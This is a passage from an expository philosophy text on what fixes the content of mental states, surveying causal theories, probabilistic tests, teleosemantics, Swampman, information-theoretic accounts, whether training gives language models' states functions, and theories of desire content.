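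Fodor denied that this happens in real minds, because almost any sensory pattern can lead to a thought of a cow in someone with suitable background beliefs. A person might recognise a cow by its smell, by a bell or from a friend's remark. No finite list covers these patterns, and Fodor did not accept an open-ended list as a possible content. Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge this reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. Also, if there are many routes and none is basic, there might be no link for the others to depend on. Even if Fodor is right about people, his reply is weakest for simple creatures, because an animal that detects sugar only with its tongue has a short list of patterns.

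Boghossian uses the point about background beliefs against Fodor as well. Someone can take a currawong for a magpie because he believes there are no currawongs in Australia, or because he trusts the Pope and the Pope has called it a magpie. To describe a situation in which only magpies cause the thought of a magpie, one would have to exclude every belief that could mislead him, and do so without mentioning what any belief is about.

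### Could probabilities do the work?

Learning periods and dependence between laws are both additions to a simpler idea, that a state means whatever its activation correlates with most reliably. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober test this idea without the additions. In a purely probabilistic causal theory, the content of a state depends only on which things can cause it and on the probabilities relating them to it. These probabilities are facts about the world, like the frequencies in the table. They can't be the animal's credences, because credences already have content.

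Roche and Sober consider only perceptual beliefs, and their test for whether a theory can handle the disjunction problem is very weak. Suppose that X and Y never hold together, that each sometimes accompanies a belief state, and that the state means X, Y or "X or Y". A theory passes if, for at least one set of probabilities, it assigns X to the state and excludes the other two candidates.

For the distality problem, Roche and Sober consider a causal chain that runs from a remote cause to X, then to a near cause, then to the state. Each link raises the probability of all the later ones. Each intermediate link also screens off the earlier ones, which means that once we know whether it occurred, learning about them doesn't change the probability of what follows. In the table, i1 comes on in 15 out of every 16 cases in which the receptors fire, whether the animal is tasting sugar or saccharin,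 and never when they don't fire. So receptor firing screens off what the animal is tasting from i1. A theory can handle the distality problem if there is at least one set of probabilities for which it assigns X as the state's content and excludes both the near and the remote cause. Roche and Sober call the task of handling both the disjunction problem and the distality problem the hard problem.

They examine eight theories. The table states each one as a rule for when i1 means sugar.

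| i1 means sugar if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| T1: given i1, sugar is certain | Fails | Fails |
| T2: given sugar, i1 is certain | Handles | Fails |
| T3: i1 raises the probability of sugar | Handles | Fails |
| T4: sugar raises the probability of i1 | Handles | Fails |
| T5: given i1, sugar is more probable than any rival | Fails | Handles |
| T6: i1 is more probable given sugar than given any rival | Handles | Fails |
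| T7: i1 raises the probability of sugar more than that of any rival | Handles | Fails |
| T8: sugar raises the probability of i1 more than any rival does | Handles | Fails |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, because if one event makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable. That leaves seven distinct theories, and none of them handles both problems.

T5 does not solve the disjunction problem. Sugar and saccharin exclude each other, so the probability of "sugar or saccharin" given i1 is the sum of their separate probabilities. In the tasting record, that sum is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If saccharin accompanies i1 even once, the sum is greater than the probability of sugar alone, so T5 assigns i1 the content "sugar or saccharin" instead of "sugar".

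T6 avoids this problem because it uses the probability of i1 given the substance tasted, rather than the reverse. Since i1 comes on in 90 per cent of the sugar tastings and 60 per cent of the saccharin tastings, the figure for the two together must lie in between. It is 300 out of 350, or about 86 per cent, so sugar scores higher than the disjunction.

Then consider the receptors. When they fire, i1 comes on 93.75 per cent of the time. Sugar can activate i1 only by making them fire, which it does 96 per cent of the time, and 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.9. In general, if we write F for the firing of the receptors,

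Pr(i1 given sugar) = Pr(F given sugar) × Pr(i1 given F) + Pr(no F given sugar) × Pr(i1 given no F).

Because F screens off sugar, the probability of i1 given sugar is an average of Pr(i1 given F), which is high, and Pr(i1 given no F), which is lower. This average is below Pr(i1 given F) unless sugar makes the receptors fire every time, in which case the two are equal and sugar still isn't favoured. T6 therefore favours the near cause over the remote one and implies that i1 means the firing of the receptors, whatever the probabilities are.

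T5 can handle the distality problem because it doesn't favor causes for being close to the state. In Roche and Sober's example, the near cause never occurs without X, but X sometimes occurs without it, so X is more probable given the state. Real receptors differ because saccharin fires them too. In the tasting record, receptor firing is certain given i1, while sugar has a probability of 0.9. If we describe the receptors more finely, so that sugar produces many different patterns, then sugar may be more probable than any one of them. But the disjunction of all the patterns may be more probable than sugar.

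Roche and Sober also build 240 hybrid theories from these seven. Half of them require a state and its content to meet several of the conditions together, and the other half accept any one of several. None handles the hard problem. A hybrid that requires T5's condition can't make sugar the content rather than the disjunction, and one that requires T2's, T6's, T7's or T8's can't make sugar the content rather than the receptors. The only other hybrid that requires conditions together combines T1 with T3, and it fails because sugar isn't certain given i1. Hybrids that accept any one of several conditions fail because they count the disjunction or the near cause as content along with sugar.

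Handling a problem in this sense is a small achievement, since a theory needs only one favourable set of probabilities to do it. T7, for example, passes the disjunction test but gives the wrong answer for the tasting record, where i1 raises the probability of sugar from 0.3 to 0.9 and that of "sugar or saccharin" from 0.35 to 1, a slightly bigger rise.

Roche and Sober consider three responses, one of which is to weaken the theories. If each rule gives only a sufficient condition for meaning sugar, it excludes no other content, so it handles neither problem. If each rule gives only a necessary condition, the theories succeed and fail in the same cases as before.

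Another way out is to replace conditional probability, which Fodor called "correlation", with correlation in the statistical sense. That measure also takes account of how common the two things are, so a disjunction doesn't automatically have the highest score. This handles the disjunction problem, but the near cause still always has a higher correlation with the state than X does. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, doesn't solve the distality problem either. A theorem of information theory implies that an earlier link in a chain can't carry more information about the end of the chain than a later link that screens it off.

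The remaining option is to change how we measure how much one thing supports another. Roche and Sober found a measure that handles both problems. It squares the probability of sugar given i1 and subtracts the square of sugar's original probability. They see this as a reason not to abandon purely probabilistic theories, but they don't claim that a theory based on this measure is correct. Nobody has explained why the probabilities should be squared and not cubed. The measure also fails whenever X and Y each make the state more probable, as sugar and saccharin both do. In the tasting record, sugar scores 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72, and "sugar or saccharin" scores 1 − 0.1225 = 0.8775.

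The result does not rule out theories that use more than probabilities. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) resembles T6 but applies only to terms for natural kinds, such as chemical substances and species. "Sugar or saccharin" is not a natural kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that patterns of sensory stimulation may not be either. Applied to the tasting record, Rupert's theory implies that i1 means sugar. But the theory assigns meaning by how reliably a kind activates the state, not how often. If saccharin had activated i1 in all 50 of its tastings, i1 would mean saccharin, even though sugar had activated it 270 times. An artificial stimulus designed to be stronger than the natural one would have the same advantage. The restriction to natural kinds also excludes much of what people value, as giving too much weight to naturalness would.

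### Reading a person's values

Suppose a woman's son works abroad, and she has a brain state with a high utility that becomes active when she gets good news about him. She has received 200 truthful letters and five that a cousin forged to spare her when things were going badly. A helper who takes the state to mean whatever is most probable when it is active will conclude that she wants her son to be well or a convincing forgery to arrive. A helper who looks for what activates it most reliably will conclude that she wants the letters themselves, or the pattern they make on her retinas. Either helper could satisfy the desire they attribute to her by sending forged letters, without helping her son.

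The forgeries account for only five of the 205 letters, so they hardly affect a description of her past, but they matter a great deal once somebody acts on the interpretation. A helper will look for the easiest way to bring about what she wants, and forging a letter is much easier than getting a man out of prison. The disjunction and distality problems both tend to add contents of this kind, such as substitutes, signals and sensations, which are usually easier to produce than the real thing. An interpretation that was right about 98 per cent of her past could therefore be wrong in almost every case where the helper acts on it.

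She would be horrified to learn about the forgeries, which is good evidence that she wanted her son to be well, and an interpreter should use it. But a theory that considers only what activates the state leaves this evidence out, because it concerns how the state connects with her other beliefs and feelings, which also need interpreting. Not every creature provides such evidence either, since the animal might go on happily eating saccharin whatever it found out.

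Causal theories also struggle to explain how we can think about things that have never affected anyone. Their defenders usually reply that the theories state only a sufficient condition for content, or that we build such ideas from parts that do have causes, as we build the idea of a unicorn from horses and horns. Someone who wants a world without war may have built that idea from the wars she knows about and the concept "not". But logical concepts like "not" are among the hardest for causal theories to explain, because nobody has ever causally interacted with negation.

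## Teleosemantics, or content from biological function

Causal theories look at what activates a state. To count some activations as mistakes, we also need to know what ought to activate it, and we can't learn that from a record of causes. Biological functions seem to provide the right kind of standard. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, and a doctor can tell that it has failed without asking what anyone intended. Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, use such functions to explain how a representation can be wrong.

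### Proper functions

A proper function is the effect for which selection favoured a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a more exact definition, which the philosopher Karen Neander gave in 1991. An item in an organism has the proper function of doing something if two conditions hold:

1. Earlier items of the same type did that thing, and by doing it contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success at passing on genes, including through relatives).
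2. This contribution caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces items of that type.

Hearts have always pumped blood and made a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function of the heart.

Because the definition refers to ancestors, an organ keeps its function even when it can't perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. If its function were only what it can do now, its failure to secrete melatonin would not count as a malfunction.

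The reference to selection is also necessary. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s, roughly, that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, and we would not call that its function.

Processes other than natural selection might also supply functions. Many philosophers include learning, which keeps behaviour that brings rewards. Justin Garson would include any process that retains some variants and discards others, even if the variants don't reproduce. The selection of neural connections in a developing brain could be one such process. These additions matter because evolution can't have prepared anyone for thoughts about saccharin or telephones.

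A state can misrepresent because the system that produces it can fail to perform its function. Suppose a visual system has the function of producing a certain state when a cat is there. If a small fox triggers the state, the system has failed to perform its function, and the state misrepresents the fox as a cat. The system needn't be damaged, since a healthy organ can also fail in bad conditions. Most work on teleosemantics concerns belief-like states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* acknowledge, and the functions of desires raise problems of their own.

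Fred Dretske, who had earlier relied on a learning period, tried out this idea in 1986. Some marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lure them upwards to their deaths. In that case, the magnets have failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because they found the sediment by following the field.

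Dretske concluded that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearer signals could be the content. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is eventually complete. The requirement also seems to rule out error in senses that work without learning.

### Frogs, toads and small dark objects

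Philosophers have debated functions and content mainly through the example of frogs and toads, which catch small moving prey. Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reported the best-known experiment in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). They used magnets to move objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of a frog's eye, and recorded the signals in single fibres of its optic nerve. One group of fibres fired when a small dark object entered their part of the visual field and moved about in it.

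These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was stuck to it and both moved together. Lettvin and his colleagues suggested that it would be hard to find a better description of such fibres than detectors of bugs within reach.

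Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neuroscientist, studied toads from the late 1960s onwards. He put a toad in a glass container, moved cardboard shapes around it and counted how often it turned to follow them. Toads often turned towards a strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does. They largely ignored the same strip when it moved at right angles to its length, and they tended to avoid large squares. Ewert also found cells in the toad's midbrain that responded in a similar pattern. Toads with damage to the thalamus and the region next to it no longer made these distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how frogs with thalamic damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

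These experiments show which features of an object trigger the response, but they do not settle whether the frog's signal means that there is a fly, a small dark moving thing or frog food. The table shows when the signal would be mistaken under each of these meanings.

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "Frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
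| A small dark beetle that frogs can eat | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet on a thread | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| A hand, after damage to the thalamus | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

### Fodor's argument that selection cannot choose

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't determine which of these contents is correct. He supposed that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. A frog that snaps at flies then snaps at exactly the same objects as one that snaps at small, dark, moving things, so it gets the same meals and leaves the same number of offspring. One biologist can say that the function of the frog's detector is to find flies, and another that its function is to find small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description we choose, then we determine the content, rather than anything about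 the frog.

The standard reply is that selection favours a trait for some of its properties and not others, even when those properties always occur together. For example, pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not, because hearts were selected for pumping blood.

This reply doesn't choose a content for the frog, because the object's appearance and nutrition both played a causal role. Its size, colour and movement set off the signal, and its nutrients kept the frog alive. Neander made the general point with an imaginary population of antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture, become healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. The frog's signal is also part of a causal chain, and the problem remains even if we drop Fodor's assumption and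 admit that many small dark objects are inedible.

Fodor later argued that selection can't separate properties that necessarily go together, such as having three sides and having three angles. He may be right, but this indeterminacy is harmless for a helper, because nobody could give a creature a figure with one property and not the other. The indeterminacy between rabbits and compensated rabbit stages is just as harmless. The choice between flies, food and moving specks does matter, and Ruth Millikan and Neander settle it by looking at different links in the causal chain.

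### Millikan's answer: what the user of the signal needs

In the theory Millikan introduced in 1984, every representation has a producer that makes it and one or more consumers that respond to it. Selection or learning must have adapted the producer and consumers to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. In the frog, the visual system produces the nerve signal and the prey-catching system consumes it. We find the content of the signal in three steps.

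1. Find the proper function of the consumer. The prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog.
2. Look at the past occasions on which the consumer performed this function and so helped frogs with such a system to survive and reproduce.
3. Ask which correspondence between the signal and the world explains its success on those occasions.

Snapping fed a frog only when there was food where it snapped, so the signal that triggers snapping means that there is frog food at that place and time. By the same reasoning, the beaver's splash means danger. The correspondence between signals and what they mean has to be systematic. Honey bees dance to tell each other where nectar is, and the direction and length of one part of the dance match the direction and distance of the nectar. A single rule assigns a content to every possible dance, much as an interpretation of a decision algorithm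 must assign contents to all its states together.

Millikan's theory doesn't require a signal to be reliable. A beaver's splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as the true ones explain why diving helped beavers survive. None of the probabilistic theories that Roche and Sober examined could assign contents in this way, because they didn't include the benefits of responding to a signal.

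It is less clear that the theory solves the distality problem. Millikan's defenders say that light and retinal images do not feed frogs, so the signal can't mean either of them. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article replies that food is no use to a frog that can't detect it, and that detection requires light from the prey and a suitable image on the retina, so the light and the image also help to explain the frog's success.

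Oxygen and gravity help to explain it too. Some interpreters exclude them by counting only conditions that are specific to the signal and normally absent without it. But that restriction doesn't exclude the retinal image, which comes and goes with the signal.

Neander raised the opposite worry, that the content will be too detailed. A frog that eats an infected fly, or snaps while a crow is nearby, may die. The correspondence that explains past success would then seem to be with uninfected food in the absence of crows. Millikan answers that the frog's signal could have this content only if its visual system were sensitive to something that carries information about infection or crows, and it isn't. It is sensitive to small, dark, moving shapes, which carry information about food because they are often edible. This answer makes content depend partly on the producer of the signal, and philosophers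 disagree about whether it departs from Millikan's original theory.

Paul Pietroski's objection concerns imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that red things cause. These kimu enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climbers escape predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn.

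On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski finds this hard to believe, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and will rush into a crowd of them if somebody plants a red flag there. Millikan accepts this result and holds that a state can represent something other than its cause. Someone trying to help the kimu might clear the valley of snorf if they agreed with Millikan, or plant red flowers if they agreed with Pietroski.

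### Neander's answer: what the senses respond to

Neander (2013, 2017) focused instead on the system that produces a representation. She argued that sensory systems have response functions, which are functions to react to one thing by doing another. For example, a visual system may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red things, and that state then means that something red is present.

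A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. No frog's eyes have ever responded to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a disposition that no frog had. The signal therefore means roughly that there is a small, dark, moving thing. Selection favoured the response because such things are often nutritious, but that fact is not part of the content. The same reasoning excludes infections and crows from the content, and implies that the kimu's state B means red. Ewert's toads would need a finer description, since they respond differently to the same strip depending on how it moves.

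To deal with the distality problem, Neander added a second condition. Suppose C is a candidate content and N is a nearer link in the causal chain, such as the light that C reflects into the eye. A sensory state means C and not N if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing the state in response to N, it did so because this was a means of producing the state in response to C, and not the other way round.

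The frog responds to prey by responding to light, but not the reverse. This reasoning does not take us from the moving speck to food, even though the frog eats by snapping at specks. The system never responded to nutritional value, so food fails the first condition.

On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. A damaged frog that snaps at a hand does misrepresent it, so the theory leaves room for error, which some philosophers denied. Neander also argued that the contents her theory assigns fit vision science, which generally assumes that the brain represents an object's visible surface before its hidden properties. The theory covers only the senses. Tomorrow cannot cause a thought about tomorrow, so Neander would need a further account of how such thoughts arise from sensory representations.

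### Shea's answer: outcomes that persist

Nicholas Shea's theory, from 2018, is broader. In his account, a system that represents things has three features.

- It produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does.
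- Something has stabilised the production of this outcome. This can be natural selection, learning, or the fact that the outcome helped this very system to survive.
- The system produces the outcome by means of internal states that correlate with features of the surroundings, or whose relations to one another mirror relations in the surroundings.

In a 2022 abstract on PhilArchive, Shea says a representation is correct under the conditions that help explain how the outcome became stable. For the frog, that condition is presumably the presence of food, as in Millikan's theory, so Shea's theory may face the same worry about infected flies and crows. Shea's theory differs in that it can cover representations an animal acquires from its own history of rewards, with no help from its ancestors, as when it learns that white bowls hold sugar. It also doesn't require dividing a brain into producers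 and consumers, which helps in interpreting a decision algorithm, where the same credence may feed into hundreds of choices.

Nicholas Agar combines the candidate contents for the frog into "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", arguing that a natural kind explains why the other properties so often occur together. Karl Bergman accepts that the content is indeterminate and compares this indeterminacy to the vagueness of ordinary words.

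Millikan's and Neander's theories also disagree about the animal with the bowl. Sugar gave its ancestors energy and saccharin gave them none, so Millikan's theory makes i1 mean something like energy-rich food, and the 30 activations by saccharin in the tasting record count as mistakes. Neander's theory probably makes i1 mean something that fits the sweet receptors, since the tongue responds only to that. Saccharin fits them, so on this reading the activations are correct. The appeal to functions explains how the animal could be wrong about saccharin, but it doesn't settle whether it is.

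### Distance and constancy

Neander's second condition has attracted much of the recent criticism. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga doubt that it is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. Peter Schulte argues that it is consistent but assigns the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and perhaps in real ones, such as smell.

Schulte's own version centers on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep perceiving a thing as the same when the signals from it change. A sheet of paper looks white in both sunlight and lamplight, although the light reaching the eye is very different. A system that corrects for the lighting seems to track the paper rather than the light, because its response stays the same while the light varies.

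In an abstract on PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar challenges this proposal with evidence from colour vision, including the chemistry of how light stimulates the eye. The proposal also has the awkward consequence that, if representing sugar requires constancy, an animal that detects sugar with one kind of receptor and makes no corrections may not represent sugar at all.

### Swampman

All these theories make content depend on the past. Donald Davidson described the best-known difficulty for such views in 1987. In his thought experiment, particles in a swamp collide by accident and form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, talks and behaves just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. According to standard teleosemantics, his organs have no functions and his brain states have no content, so he believes nothing and wants nothing.

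Many people find this hard to believe, and it is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to infer values from a brain. Suppose an accident produced a copy of the animal with the bowl. Both animals would run the same decision algorithm, with the same credences and utilities, and sugar would affect their bodies in the same way. Yet the theory implies that the original has desires a helper could satisfy and that the copy has none.

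Defenders have tried to weaken the intuition. Neander argued that we are used to inferring functions from the appearance of design, and that this habit misleads us in cases that never occur in nature. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, identical except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. We want to call the gauge broken, but nobody made it to measure anything.

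This is more persuasive for gauges than for minds. If Swampman has the sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that seeming has content. Dretske was prepared to deny that Swampman is conscious. Neander and David Papineau hold instead that a creature could be conscious without having genuine representations.

Millikan and Neander also argue that the intuition is no evidence against them. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H2O, but such water was never possible, because water is H2O. Content might likewise turn out to be a matter of history. Biology already has categories that depend on history, since an accidental copy of a woman's daughter would not be her daughter. Papineau similarly argues that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so it doesn't matter whether Swampman would have beliefs. Schulte objects that a theory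 can't reduce content to selection and also allow that content could exist without selection.

The comparison with water shows that an intuition can't refute the theory on its own, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that a helper should ignore the copied animal. Shea's theory softens the result, because the copy's internal states would begin to acquire functions once they had helped it survive for a while. Other philosophers leave history out altogether. Bence Nanay, for example, holds roughly that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Fabian Hundertmark argues, in a 2024 abstract on PhilArchive, that every theory without history faces a dilemma, because it has to rely on what the producers or consumers of representations are disposed to do. Damage can remove a disposition, which makes it harder to say what a damaged system is getting wrong.

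### Meaning as information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a more radical alternative in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define semantic information as the information a system needs about its surroundings to maintain its own existence. They reject definitions that depend on a system's history because they want theirs to apply to any physical system, including artificial organisms that never evolved.

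1. Choose a system, an environment, a period of time and a probability distribution over their starting states.
2. Measure how strongly the states of the system and the environment correlate. This is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call syntactic information, and it takes no account of meaning.
3. Scramble some of the correlation and compare how well the system maintains itself with and without the scrambling. The measure of this is the system's viability, which they define as its negative entropy. A living bird stays within a narrow range of states, whereas a dead one decays into any of a vast number.
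4. Find the scrambling that destroys the most correlation without reducing viability. Whatever correlation is left is the semantic information.

The value of the information is the viability at the end of the period without scrambling minus the viability with scrambling. It is close to zero for rocks, because a rock moved to another field lasts just as long. It is also low for hurricanes, since a hurricane does equally well over any similar stretch of warm ocean. It is high for birds that hide food, because more of them starve if they are put in woods where their memories don't match the hiding places.

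Suppose a bird has hidden its food under one of four trees, each equally likely, and remembers which one. It also remembers whether the gate to the wood is red or green, which are equally likely. Its brain carries 2 bits of information about the food and 1 bit about the gate. Scrambling the memory of the gate does the bird no harm, so 2 of the 3 bits are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert take the content of a brain state to be the probabilities of the states of the environment, given that brain state, after the harmless scrambling. If the bird remembers the oak and a red gate, the content of its brain state is that the food is certainly under the oak and the gate is equally likely to be red or green.

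Swampman could have semantic information by this definition. He would presumably start with very little, because nothing would have matched his brain to the swamp, but he would gain some as soon as he looked around and used what he saw to stay alive.

The definition captures what a system needs to survive much better than what its owner values. The animal with the lever may care most about its distant young, but knowing that the lever feeds them does nothing to keep the animal itself alive, so the definition would count that knowledge as meaningless. The definition also gives each brain state a set of probabilities rather than a condition that is either true or false. If 5 per cent of the birds in some brain state have mistaken an ash for an oak, the content of that state is 95 per cent oak and 5 per cent ash. The confusion becomes part of the content, as it did in the simplest causal theory.

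### Functions from training

Training could also supply a history of selection. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that this process gives the weights functions, because training retains arrangements that reduce errors much as natural selection retains traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction of lower loss, but they consider this difference irrelevant because in both cases there is a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

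Neander's definition refers to ancestors and genotypes, so as it stands it doesn't cover training. Goldstein and Levinstein's argument needs a looser idea of selection, such as Garson's.

Sceptics reply that the only function training could confer is to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words, and illustrate this with a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues never gave the model the rules or showed it a board. They then trained a second program to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and this program was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they edited the activity that seemed to represent a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

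This is good evidence that the model uses those internal states in choosing its moves, but it doesn't show that they are about a board. The list of moves completely determines the position, so every fact about a square corresponds to a fact about the list. Fodor's assumption that two properties always coincide was artificial for flies, but it is exactly true here. Neander's approach, which considers only what the states respond to, seems to imply that they are about the list, because the model never received anything else. Millikan's approach might imply that they are about the board if their correspondence with a position best explains the model's successful predictions.

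Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more basic objection to teleosemantics and several other theories. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation. But teleosemantics applies only to states that a system already uses to guide what it does, and Wu argues that an account of how a physical system first came to represent anything must also explain this organised use. Wu grants that explaining why states get one content and not another is the proper task of teleosemantics.

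Anyone who finds credences and utilities in a brain already assumes that its states guide its choices, so the charge doesn't affect how those states should be interpreted. The charge is stronger against language models, because people still dispute whether their internal states guide behaviour in the right way to count as representations. A model's training history would not settle that dispute by itself.

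## What fixes the content of desires

Philosophers developed causal theories and most versions of teleosemantics to explain how a state can represent what its surroundings are like. Desires, however, are directive states, meaning that they specify what to bring about. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, beliefs have the function of matching the world, whereas desires have the function of making the world match them.

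The object of a desire usually doesn't cause it, and may never exist. Hunger typically comes from an empty stomach, with no food in sight. If hunger were about its most reliable cause, a hungry animal would want an empty stomach. Neander's theory does a little better. It bases content on what a system has the function of responding to, so it would probably make hunger mean that the body is short of energy. That is a reasonable account of what hunger indicates, but the animal wants food.

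Desires also differ from beliefs in that a mismatch with the world leaves them unsatisfied, not false. A theory of desire therefore has to distinguish what would satisfy a desire from the many other things that may follow from acting on it.

Where a belief and a desire share a symbol, as with i1, the desire can take its content from the belief. But a newborn can presumably be thirsty without any concept of water, so several philosophers have tried to explain the content of at least some desires directly.

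*Pleasure and Desire* argues that desires can be incorrect, just as beliefs can, because a desire includes some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which represents how good or bad an option is in evolutionary terms. On this view, an animal that craves saccharin misjudges its value. But we still need to know whether the animal is judging sugar, sweetness or calories.

### Satisfaction that ends the urge

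On the most widely held theory, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains. Jamie Whyte combined this idea with a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, that a belief is true if the actions based on it would succeed. Philosophers call the result success semantics. It rests on two principles:

- A belief is true under the condition that would be enough for the actions it causes to satisfy the desires behind them.
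- A desire is satisfied by the result that its actions are guaranteed to have if the beliefs behind them are true.

Each principle relies on the other, so together they settle very little. Both interpretations of the unlabelled bowl fit the two principles, because under either one, if the animal's belief is true, it gets what it wants by eating.

Whyte's way out, in a 1991 paper, was to find some basic desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the idea as follows. A result satisfies a basic desire if two conditions hold:

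1. The desire causes an action, the action causes the result, and the result makes the desire go away.
2. When this happens, the animal becomes more likely to do the same thing the next time it has the desire.

Bertrand Russell proposed something like the first condition in 1921. The second condition excludes results that end a desire without satisfying it. Chandler's example is a glass of sour milk, which can end a desire for food but won't encourage anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry. If sugar ends the animal's craving and brings it back to the white bowl the next day, the craving was for sugar.

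It follows that saccharin satisfies the craving too, if it has the same effects. Whyte recognised this problem, and also the opposite one, in which people get what they want without noticing. If a man wants his lost ring back in the house and a neighbour quietly returns it to a drawer, his desire is satisfied, but he goes on searching. Whyte's solution was to count only results that would still end the desire and reinforce the action however much the person's perception improved. This gives the right answer for the woman with the forged letters, because with sharper eyes she would spot the forgeries and they would no longer satisfy her.

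Whyte's rule works less well for the animal. Suppose a keener tongue let it notice the bitter aftertaste of saccharin, and it refused to eat saccharin. It may have wanted sugar all along, or it may have wanted a pure sweet taste, in which case a better sweetener would satisfy it just as well. Suppose it also became able to taste the difference between beet sugar and cane sugar, and began to eat only cane. Either it had never wanted beet sugar or its new ability had given it a new desire, and Whyte's rule doesn't settle which. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming something about what the person wants. We could define an improvement as any increase in the ability to tell things apart, but then we would need to know which differences matter to the person.

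Other desires can't be basic because their satisfaction comes too late to reinforce anything. Chandler's examples are the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants prosper. Whyte hoped to explain the contents of these desires in stages, with basic desires fixing the contents of some beliefs, and those beliefs fixing the contents of further desires.

Chandler argues that this can't work. Suppose we know what hunger is for and want to use it to interpret a belief that sends a man to the fridge. The same belief might also combine with a desire to feed his neighbour's cat. To apply the first principle, we must find what would make actions succeed for every desire the belief could serve, so we need to know what the second desire is for before we can interpret the belief. If the belief serves no other desires, we can interpret it, but we can't then use it to interpret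 any other desires.

One could reply that we should look for contents that satisfy all the principles at once, rather than in stages. Basic desires would still rule out many interpretations. If the animal with the lever used the same belief to find its own meals, its hunger would help to show what the belief was about. But its belief about what the lever does for its distant young may serve only its desire concerning them. In that case, the caring and cruel interpretations of the animal fit the principles equally well. Success semantics therefore helps most with appetites, and least with concerns whose outcomes never affect the one who has them.

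Chandler also doubts the second principle. If the animal's beliefs about the bowl are true, eating is guaranteed to get it sugar, but also to empty the bowl and perhaps to rot its teeth.

### The effect a desire was selected to produce

Desire must be more than a disposition to act. In an example from Dennis Stampe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, which disposes him to serve that way, but he doesn't want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can explain why. They hold that desires are states with the function of producing actions that satisfy them, and the player's belief doesn't have the function of causing double faults.

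Papineau also uses functions to fix content. He says a desire is satisfied by "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce", and he derives the contents of beliefs from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of someone who walks to the fridge because of a desire that past selection favoured for getting food. The walk would get them food only if the fridge had food in it, so they believe that it does. For the animal, the result is much the same as on Millikan's theory. Its craving would be for something rich in energy, so saccharin would not satisfy the craving, even if the animal stopped eating and came back for more the next day.

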